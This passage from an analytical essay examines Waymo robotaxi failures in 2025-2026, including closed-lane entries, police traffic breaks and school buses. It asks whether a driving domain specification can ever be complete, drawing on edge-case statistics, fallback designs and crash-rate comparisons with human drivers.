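Eleven events are too few to show that driving into a closed lane is safe, even though none caused an injury and the cars could presumably still detect and avoid people and machinery inside the zones. If one such entry in five led to a collision, there would still be about a 9 per cent chance of no collisions in eleven entries, assuming that the events were independent.

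Roadworkers who believe a lane is closed may also step backwards into it without looking or leave a machine across it. Even a car that avoids everything it can see may have very little time at freeway speed to avoid a worker who does this. Waymo's reply concerns the outcome of the entries into closed lanes, while the DMV objected to how often they recurred.

### Police who direct traffic

In a traffic break, one or more patrol cars join a freeway with their lights on and weave slowly across all the lanes so nobody behind can pass. This clears a stretch of road ahead, which gives a crew time to remove debris or deal with a crash. Hogan has seen a single officer hold back six lanes this way.

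On 6 November, a Waymo encountered a traffic break on I-280 and tried to get past the patrol cars. According to Rivers, it briefly drove onto the shoulder. Waymo's count of eight closed-lane events includes that date, so the traffic break may be one of them.

No sign or cone marks a traffic break, and the closed area moves with the patrol cars, so a map or list of planned closures does not help. A patrol car occupies only one lane at any moment, so software that uses only current positions will detect a slow vehicle with room to pass. The patrol car signals the closure by weaving across the lanes, a pattern that takes several seconds to recognise.

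Waymo's other police recall followed a collision at a junction where an officer was directing traffic. The car had followed the officer's directions, but then something temporarily hid the officer from view. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals, so the car probably stopped when told to, then moved off when it could no longer see the officer. Waymo had finished updating its fleet by 6 November, two weeks before it announced the recall.

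A traffic light shows its colour continuously, but an officer may raise a hand for only a second or two, and that instruction may stay in force until the officer gives another signal. A car has to store the instruction even after the officer is out of view, and detect when it lapses. The car will obey a green light that the officer has overruled if it discards the instruction too soon, or stay at the junction after the officer has left if it never does.

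The car made a similar mistake in the autumn school bus cases, where it stopped correctly but set off too early. A test that checks only whether the car stops would pass it both times. Torc's engineers ask for each behaviour to have a defined end as well as a defined beginning, and these cases support that part of their template.

### Classifying the cases

Waymo's published domain lists none of these conditions, but traffic law or Waymo's own publications cover nearly all of them. The table therefore starts with what the car had to do.

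| Case | What the car had to do | Did it detect the condition? | Likely cause | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, autumn 2025 | Stay stopped until the bus's signals end | Yes | Policy failure, set off by a change in prediction | High: Waymo described the mechanism |
| School bus in Austin, January 2026 | The same | It was unsure and asked | Fleet support failure: the agent's answer was wrong | Moderate: the NTSB's account is preliminary |
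| Phoenix ramps, April 2026 | Stay out of a closed ramp | No | Perception failure | High |
| Bay Area cones, May 2026 | Stay out of a closed lane | Unclear | Perception failure, policy failure or both | High that it was one of these, low on which |
| US 101, November 2026 | Stay out of a closed lane | Unclear | Perception or policy failure | Low: Waymo has not published a cause |
| I-280 traffic break, November 2026 | Stay behind the patrol cars | It probably saw the cars but not what they meant | Perception failure or missing behaviour requirement | Low: the main evidence is video from outside |
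| Officer hidden from view, 2026 | Obey the signal until the officer changes it | Yes, then it lost sight of the officer | Missing behaviour requirement, on how long a signal lasts | Low: Waymo's public account is short |

The January case only loosely fits the definition of a fleet support failure, because the agent had time to answer but got the answer wrong. More staff would not have prevented the error, though a clearer camera view or a second opinion might have.

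The autumn school bus failures could also count as a specification gap, if nobody at Waymo had written down which rule should take priority. Policy failure seems the better label because Texas law already prohibited drivers from passing a stop arm to get out of the bus's way.

### Repairing one situation at a time

Waymo's April measures dealt with freeway closures, after its cars had driven past ramp signs. In May, its cars drove between cones. The June repair covered construction zones, and the November recall covers closed lanes, a wider category that can include a traffic break with no construction nearby. The description of the defect seems to have widened each time to include the latest failure.

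Several things could explain why the problem returned. The autumn closures may have looked different from the ones Waymo trained on, or the June repair may have reduced the failures without ending them. A later software release may also have undone part of that repair, as the August 2025 release broke the cars' behaviour around school buses while changing something else. Waymo hasn't said which explanation is right, and the remedy depends on the cause. More training examples would help with unfamiliar closures but would offer little protection against a release that disturbs the order of priorities.

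The first time Hogan met a traffic break, he had no idea what it was, but he slowed down and stayed behind the patrol cars. He didn't need anyone to describe the situation to him first, because flashing lights and a swerving police car were reason enough to be careful. His experience counts against his own view that situations involving human directions have to be "encountered and solved as they come", much as people learn them. That view still has some merit, since nobody can write down every gesture a police officer might make.

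One part of the June repair works like that. The car slows down when it may be in a construction zone, without first having to identify the type of closure, so the rule can help with layouts that no engineer has described. It has the same weakness as slowing down for floodwater, because a slower car can still drive into the closed lane. To be useful, the rule must also specify how the car should leave the lane, or where it should stop if it can't.

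Engineers can also make a repair for one situation work in similar ones. They can test every new release on each past failure and on variations of it, such as wider gaps between the cones, a missing sign, or an officer who disappears behind a bus for two seconds or twenty. These tests would catch a release that breaks an old repair, but only in the situations someone thought to test.

The DMV has asked for more than a repair of the two November incidents. Before freeways reopen, it wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, according to Potter. It has given no timetable and hasn't published a pass mark. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a car fails at fewer than one closure in 1,000, Waymo would need about 3,000 representative closures without a failure. It can collect some of them now, because its cars still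 drive on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel. Waymo would arguably have to restart the count if a new release changed how the cars predict or plan.

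## Whether a list of conditions can ever be complete

Each of Waymo's 2026 fixes to its cars' freeway driving dealt with the latest kind of closure, and within months the cars drove into another. This approach can work if the situations that matter are limited in number and the fleet meets most of them early. If they are practically endless, a longer list won't be enough, and the cars need a way to handle situations nobody has described.

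### Why engineers doubt that a city can be described

Marko, Möhlmann and colleagues (2020) argue in *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* that it is "inherently impossible" to define a domain that describes every situation a car must cope with. To define a domain, engineers divide the world into a part the car has to handle and a part they can ignore. Anything physically possible can happen on a road, so every such division is wrong somewhere. Engineers still have to make one because a specification must be finite.

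A list of conditions is easier to complete for motorways than for city streets. Engineers know the usual traffic and weather on motorways, and might overlook only something like a cyclist, whom the law keeps off the road. City streets present unknown situations considerably more often. They also change, so a list that was complete in 2019 could have been incomplete a year later. During the Covid-19 pandemic most pedestrians suddenly wore masks, and Marko and colleagues point out that developers might have to retrain perception software for that.

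The international standard ISO 21448 starts from the same problem. It covers the "safety of the intended functionality", which concerns harm caused by a system in which no part has broken. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) says the standard deals with incomplete requirements and technical limitations, which correspond roughly to specification gaps and perception failures.

Under the SOTIF standard, developers sort scenarios by whether they are known and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour, according to the literature review *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023). The aim is to shrink the group that is both unknown and hazardous. For Waymo, a flooded 40 mph road was a known hazardous scenario by 20 April 2026 at the latest, because one of its cars had just driven into such a road.

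The standard allows some scenarios to remain unknown. According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024), developers must evaluate the known scenarios one by one and use statistical testing to argue that the risk from unknown ones is low enough. Even a large number of unknown scenarios can pose little risk if they are very rare or do little harm.

### One sentence can cover endless conditions

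Marko and colleagues are right that no list can name every situation, but a specification can cover situations without naming them. Shakeri notes that a finite set of statements may specify a domain with infinitely many combinations of conditions. For example, "speed below 60 km/h" covers infinitely many speeds. Similarly, "do not drive onto a surface unless there is good reason to think it will carry the car" covers floodwater, wet concrete and sinkholes that haven't opened yet.

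No finite list can name every condition, but a general description can cover them all. The phrase "all conditions" does, and Waymo's published domain comes close to using it. But engineers can't derive tests from such a general phrase, and a regulator can't learn from it how deep the water may be.

The rule about surfaces is more useful because it covers conditions that nobody listed and still specifies what the car should do. Traffic law has similar rules. California's basic speed law, for example, forbids driving faster than is reasonable for the weather, visibility and traffic, without listing every kind of weather.

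Under a general rule, the car must still work out whether the rule applies. The San Antonio car had put the flooded road in roughly the right category but drove in anyway. Testers can also try only some of the surfaces the rule covers. Shinde and colleagues cite research that found a persistent gap between the number of scenarios statistically required for highly automated vehicles and the number computers can feasibly run.

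The argument therefore holds only in a narrower form. Engineers can write a description that covers every condition, but they can't check how the car behaves in all of them.

### Rare events that are common together

How much this matters depends on how often cars meet something new. Koopman (2018), the safety engineer who later criticised Waymo's handling of the blackout, described two imaginary cars in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk at a NASA workshop. Each car meets a dangerous surprise once every million miles. Their developers test them for a billion miles and fix every surprise they find.

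| | Few kinds of surprise | Many kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 100 | 100,000 |
| Average distance between encounters with any one kind | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| What a billion miles of testing finds | Every kind, about ten times each | About 1 per cent of the kinds |
| Distance between surprises after the fixes | Very long, with luck | 1.01 million miles |

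Both developers have seen about a thousand surprises and worked equally hard, but the second's car is hardly any safer. Each remaining kind of surprise is so rare that engineers could reasonably dismiss it, yet together they still produce one every million miles or so. Statisticians call a distribution like this heavy-tailed. In his post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman warned that it could defeat a simplistic "drive/fail/fix" approach.

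Combinations of conditions are one reason to expect a heavy tail. Twenty conditions that can each be present or absent give more than a million combinations, though most are harmless. In *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) call a combination of ordinary conditions a corner case, and count it as an edge case only if it is rare and creates a new problem. For example, an icy road with a low sun may need no special design work if the car already handles ice and glare.

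In a later essay, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman instead defines an edge case for a car as anything with too few examples in its training data, even if people see it every day. This definition usefully corrects companies that excuse a failure by calling it rare.

But he also writes that any mistake without an equipment defect is an edge case by definition, which is too broad. Waymo traced its school bus failures of autumn 2025 to new predictions that disrupted the priority between two rules, and more pictures of school buses might not have prevented them. If every such mistake counts as an edge case, nobody can use the term to count how many mistakes rare situations cause.

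Koopman's numbers are invented, and his slide on the heavy tail has a question mark in its title. An operator could check which of the two cars its fleet resembles.

### Estimating what the fleet has not yet met

The method comes from the statisticians I. J. Good and Alan Turing. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) introduces it with an urn of coloured balls. Someone draws balls, puts each one back, and wants to know the chance that the next will have a colour they haven't drawn yet. Although they can't count the undrawn colours, they can count those drawn exactly once.

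For a robotaxi fleet, let n be the number of unusual encounters in the log and f₁ the number of kinds that appear in it exactly once. Then

P(next encounter is of a new kind) ≈ f₁ / n

Suppose the log has 1,000 encounters, and 40 kinds appear once each. The estimated chance that the next encounter will be of a kind not in the log is 40/1,000, or 4 per cent. An entry picked at random from the log has a 4 per cent chance of being one of those 40, and so of having no match among the other 999. The chance is nearly the same for the next encounter, which is compared with 1,000 entries instead of 999.

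In the log of Koopman's first car, nearly every kind of surprise would appear several times, so the estimate would be close to zero. In the second car's log, about 990 of 1,000 encounters would be of kinds that appear only once, so the estimate would be 99 per cent. A fleet at 4 per cent is much closer to the first car. If its engineers fixed everything in the log, they would remove about 96 per cent of its future surprises.

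The result depends on how finely engineers sort the log. "Flooded road" may appear fifty times, while "flooded road at night, 40 mph limit, fast current" appears once. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) shows this effect in data from motion sensors worn on the body. Adding the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement to the original 14 activities produced 78 distinct states from the same recordings, and a larger share of states had too little data. An operator could therefore get a more favorable estimate just by using broader categories.

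The estimate also does not account for harm, because a new kind of parade float counts as much as a new way for a car to end up submerged. Pal and colleagues suggest weighting each state by its consequences, but someone then has to assign weights to states nobody has seen.

The formula's most serious weakness for a large fleet is that it assumes encounters are independent. Suppose a blackout darkens a whole district, and the next 1,000 encounters are all cars meeting dark signals there. At 4 per cent, the operator would have expected about 40 encounters with new kinds of situation, but all 1,000 are of a kind the log has never recorded. Afterwards the log has 2,000 entries and still only 40 situations that appear once, so the estimate falls to 2 per cent, although the fleet has met only one new event.

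If the operator counts the blackout as a single event, the log has 1,001 entries and 41 single appearances, and the estimate stays at about 4 per cent. The operator still can't use the estimate to predict how many cars the next new event will affect. Koopman, Kane and Black give other examples of events that reach many cars together, including wildfires, Halloween costumes and the change to summer time.

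An operator could build such a log from its cars' requests for remote assistance, but these cover only situations where the software detected that it needed help. Waymo's report on San Antonio mentions no such request, so the log might not have included that encounter.

### Keep extending the list

Operators have four main ways to deal with conditions they haven't listed, and the most familiar is to add each one as it turns up. This works well for anything that recurs. Waymo says its fleet drives millions of miles a week, so its cars regularly encounter pedestrians stepping out from behind parked cars. A problem that one car encounters can lead to a fix in thousands of others, whereas human drivers mostly have to learn from their own mistakes.

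If the remaining conditions form a heavy tail, with many that are each rare, they would be expensive to find. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020), which Koopman co-wrote, argues that developers might not be able to afford to find enough of them, even if their cars pass every test for known hazards.

Adding a condition to the list also doesn't guarantee the car will handle it, as the repeated work-zone failures showed. Koopman's essay cites a Wired report on a school district that tried and failed to help Waymo train its cars to stop for buses. He suspects that end-to-end learning is the cause, because engineers struggle to identify which examples will correct a learned error. Waymo's system isn't purely end-to-end, so this may be only part of the explanation.

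### Forbid whatever has no name

The second approach applies the restrictive reading of a domain while the car is driving. Koopman's 2018 talk described one such design, the doer/checker pair. The "doer" is learned software that proposes actions. The "checker" is simpler, conventional code that permits only actions inside a region engineers specified as safe, and otherwise triggers a safety response. Engineers don't have to foresee every danger, because they only need to describe some safe conditions, and they can deliberately make the region smaller than necessary.

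The checker relies on information from perception, so if perception classifies wet concrete as ordinary road, the checker will also treat driving onto it as safe. Koopman's slides proposed a validation method for every other part of the driving system but had question marks beside machine learning.

A rule against driving in unfamiliar situations works only if the car can recognise them. Marko and colleagues want a car to determine at all times whether it is in a situation that its developers have tested, or one that is safely equivalent. False alarms make this hard. Suppose one scene in 10,000 is truly unfamiliar, and a detector catches 99 per cent of those while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of ordinary scenes. It would raise about 100 false alarms for every real one. Stopping at every alarm would itself be hazardous, but the detector would be of little use if the car ignored most of them.

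*Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (2026) tested four vision-language models as a more flexible kind of detector, "ODD sensors" that identify domain conditions in images. The models had no training for this task. The researchers gave them a custom set of images and Mapillary Vistas, a public collection of street photographs, and compared ways of writing the instructions and what each cost to run. They consider the results promising.

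Such a detector makes a list much easier to extend, because an engineer could add "flooded roadway" by editing a sentence instead of collecting thousands of labelled pictures. But the experiment tested whether the models could detect elements of a written domain, so it is weaker evidence that they would detect something the domain leaves out. Prompting a model to flag anything strange in the scene would be closer to what the restrictive approach requires, but would bring back the problem of false alarms.

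### Stop, or ask a person

No list can name every condition a robotaxi might meet, but its instructions can still be complete if they end with a rule for all other cases, as a programmer ends a series of tests with "else". That rule is usually to stop, ask for help, or both. Operators can write it without knowing in advance what the other cases are.

No single action is safe in every unlisted condition. The Cruise car on Post Street, for example, stopped in the space a ladder truck needed. A better fallback rule would depend on where the car is, and might have it clear a junction before waiting.

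Koopman thinks robotaxis are not currently viable for general use without remote staff, except within very tight limits. He lists four things that have to go right:

- The car has to know when to ask, although machine learning tends to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations.
- The agent has to understand the scene, which may depend on a "road closed" sign that the car passed a quarter of a mile earlier.
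- The agent needs enough time and enough control over the car to solve the problem.
- The company has to keep agents' mistakes rare, because the car often can't detect them.

Human helpers can make mistakes, as one did in Austin in January 2026 by giving a robotaxi the wrong answer about a school bus. A fleet is most exposed when many cars need help at once, as the queue for help during the San Francisco blackout showed, and Koopman wants companies to plan for such surges. Human help therefore suits unusual situations that cars meet one at a time and is weakest when an event affects hundreds of cars together.

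### Rely on general driving competence

People drive without a list of conditions. Koopman once saw a person at the side of the road and a dog standing in the middle of it. He could have driven between them, but something looked odd, so he slowed down before he had identified the danger. Then he noticed that the dog was on its hind legs, straining against a cable leash that he couldn't see.

A car with this kind of competence could handle many conditions that no engineer had described, though it would still make some human mistakes, such as driving into floodwater. The bigger difficulty for a regulator is judging how far the competence extends. A car that copes with a hundred strange scenes has probably learned something general, but nobody can be sure from those scenes which others it could handle.

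Developers hope that models which reason in language will supply some of this competence. Vision-language-action models take in camera images and produce a written explanation and a path for the car. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) tested how they react to the unexpected by editing 66 real driving scenes to insert plausible hazards that should change the car's plan. The researchers calibrated an automated judge, which then compared the model's output before and after each edit and scored separately whether the explanation identified the hazard and whether the planned path responded to it.

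The separate scores matter because a model can describe a hazard correctly and then plan to drive into it. An engineer who read only the explanations would miss that failure. The San Antonio case was similar, although that car's software may not have used words.

Sixty-six scenes can expose a bad model, but they are too few to justify approving a good one. If a model passed half of them, its true success rate could easily be 12 percentage points higher or lower. A model that passed all 66 could still fail in about 4 per cent of similar scenes. The test also includes only hazards that engineers thought of, even though those hazards are new to the model.

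The survey *Rethinking Language's Role in Efficient VLA for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes unfamiliar scenes as underexplored for vision-language-action (VLA) models. Citing work from 2025, it notes that the models still fail in unstructured cases, partly because researchers have few benchmarks for them. The language component is meant to help most in strange situations, but it has had the least training on them. To save computing time, some designs run it only when a scene seems to need it. This amounts to guessing which scenes are unfamiliar, and the survey finds that designers haven't checked those guesses against any measure of unfamiliarity. Training can also reward an explanation for sounding plausible even when it doesn't match the scene.

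### The four answers applied to three failures

| Answer | Wet concrete, 2023 | San Francisco blackout, 2025 | San Antonio flood, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the list | A map of planned roadworks would have been enough | Would have helped if the new entry covered a whole district | Standard vocabularies already listed flooded roads |
| Forbid the unnamed | No help if the software took the concrete for road | Cars would have stopped at dark signals and blocked junctions anyway | Might have worked, because the car had detected the water |
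| Stop or ask a person | No sign that the car had any doubt | Caused the queue | Would have worked if the car had stopped before the water |
| General competence | Most drivers would have noticed the cones and workers | A driver would expect the next signal to be dark too | Uncertain, because people also drive into floods |

None of the four approaches would have dealt with all three failures, and operators already combine them. The most sensible combination seems to be a list for conditions that recur and general rules for the rest, with a requirement that the car slow down and decide again before it reaches anything it can't identify. The car also needs a fallback for when no person answers. This combination would still not cover cases in which the software is wrong but registers no uncertainty, and making the document longer can't fix that.

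### The objection from the crash record

Waymo argues, with good reason, that if its cars couldn't handle many of the difficult situations people meet, their crash rates would not be so much lower than those of human drivers. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. They had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82 per cent below the human benchmark of 3.77. Their rate of crashes with serious injuries or deaths was 95 per cent below the human benchmark for such crashes.

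The company takes data on its own crashes from its reports to NHTSA, and data on human drivers' crashes from police records in the areas where it operates. It raises the human injury figure because drivers fail to report about 32 per cent of injury crashes. It also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since busy streets have more crashes per mile.

This record is relevant to incompleteness because it includes injury crashes whether or not an engineer had foreseen the conditions. Waymo's total is about one injury crash for every 1.5 million miles, so unlisted conditions can't have caused injury crashes more often than that. Whatever conditions are missing from Waymo's specification, they have not caused enough injuries to cancel the cars' advantage.

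Independent researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety used a different method in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). They read the crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and judged which incidents a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, they also found lower rates for Waymo than for human drivers, by 68 per cent for such crashes and 81 per cent for injuries.

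The size of the advantage depends heavily on the benchmark. For San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Waymo's adjustments for unreported crashes and busy streets probably explain part of the gap, and the two studies cover different years. Teoh and colleagues add that nearly half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, which left fewer people to injure. Their human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so beating it doesn't show that a car drives as well as a careful person.

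In January, Zipper (2026) published *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*. The evidence now seems strong enough to reject that claim for injuries on city streets, but the claim is still fair for deaths, because Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles to compare fatal crashes separately.

### What a crash rate leaves out

Most of the failures between 2022 and 2026 were not crashes. Waymo's analysis counts an unexpected stop in the road only if another vehicle then hits the stopped car. It leaves out the stalled Waymo that delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes during the blackout, and the close calls with pedestrians and cyclists that SFist (2026) mentions in its summary of CNN's investigation.

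Waymo also includes only crashes in which something touched its car. If a driver swerved around a stalled Waymo and hit a cyclist, the crash would be left out. This rule makes the comparison fairer, because police data don't count untouched vehicles as part of a crash, but it also means the comparison can't measure this kind of harm. The closed freeway lanes are missing because the analysis covers only surface streets.

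Teoh and colleagues found that other drivers ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40 per cent less often than into the back of human-driven ones. The estimate rests on only 13 such crashes, so the true rate could be about the same as for human drivers, but there is no sign that unexpected stops made rear-end collisions much more common.

City records can fill part of the gap. Fast Company obtained data from San Francisco's Traffic Management Center, and Futurism's *Beta Tested* (2026) cites the data as evidence that driverless cars drain city resources "at an alarming rate". Such records include staff time and blocked streets that do not appear in any crash report. To judge the rate, a reader would also need to know how many miles the cars drove and how often human drivers caused the same trouble.

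Comparable figures for human drivers rarely exist. In 2023, Understanding AI's *Do driverless cars have a first responder problem?* found no statistics on human drivers to compare with the San Francisco fire department's incidents with robotaxis. Without them, critics can't show that robotaxis obstruct emergency crews more often per mile than human drivers do, and Waymo can't disprove it with its crash record.

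Crash rates are least informative about many cars failing together. For ordinary crashes, 271 million miles is a large sample because a crash can happen on any mile, but for a blackout across a third of a city, the sample size is the number of such blackouts. The Fortune report on the December outage describes one of very few that a large driverless fleet has been through. Another hundred million miles on ordinary days would improve the estimate of injury crashes but provide almost no evidence of how a thousand cars would behave after an earthquake.
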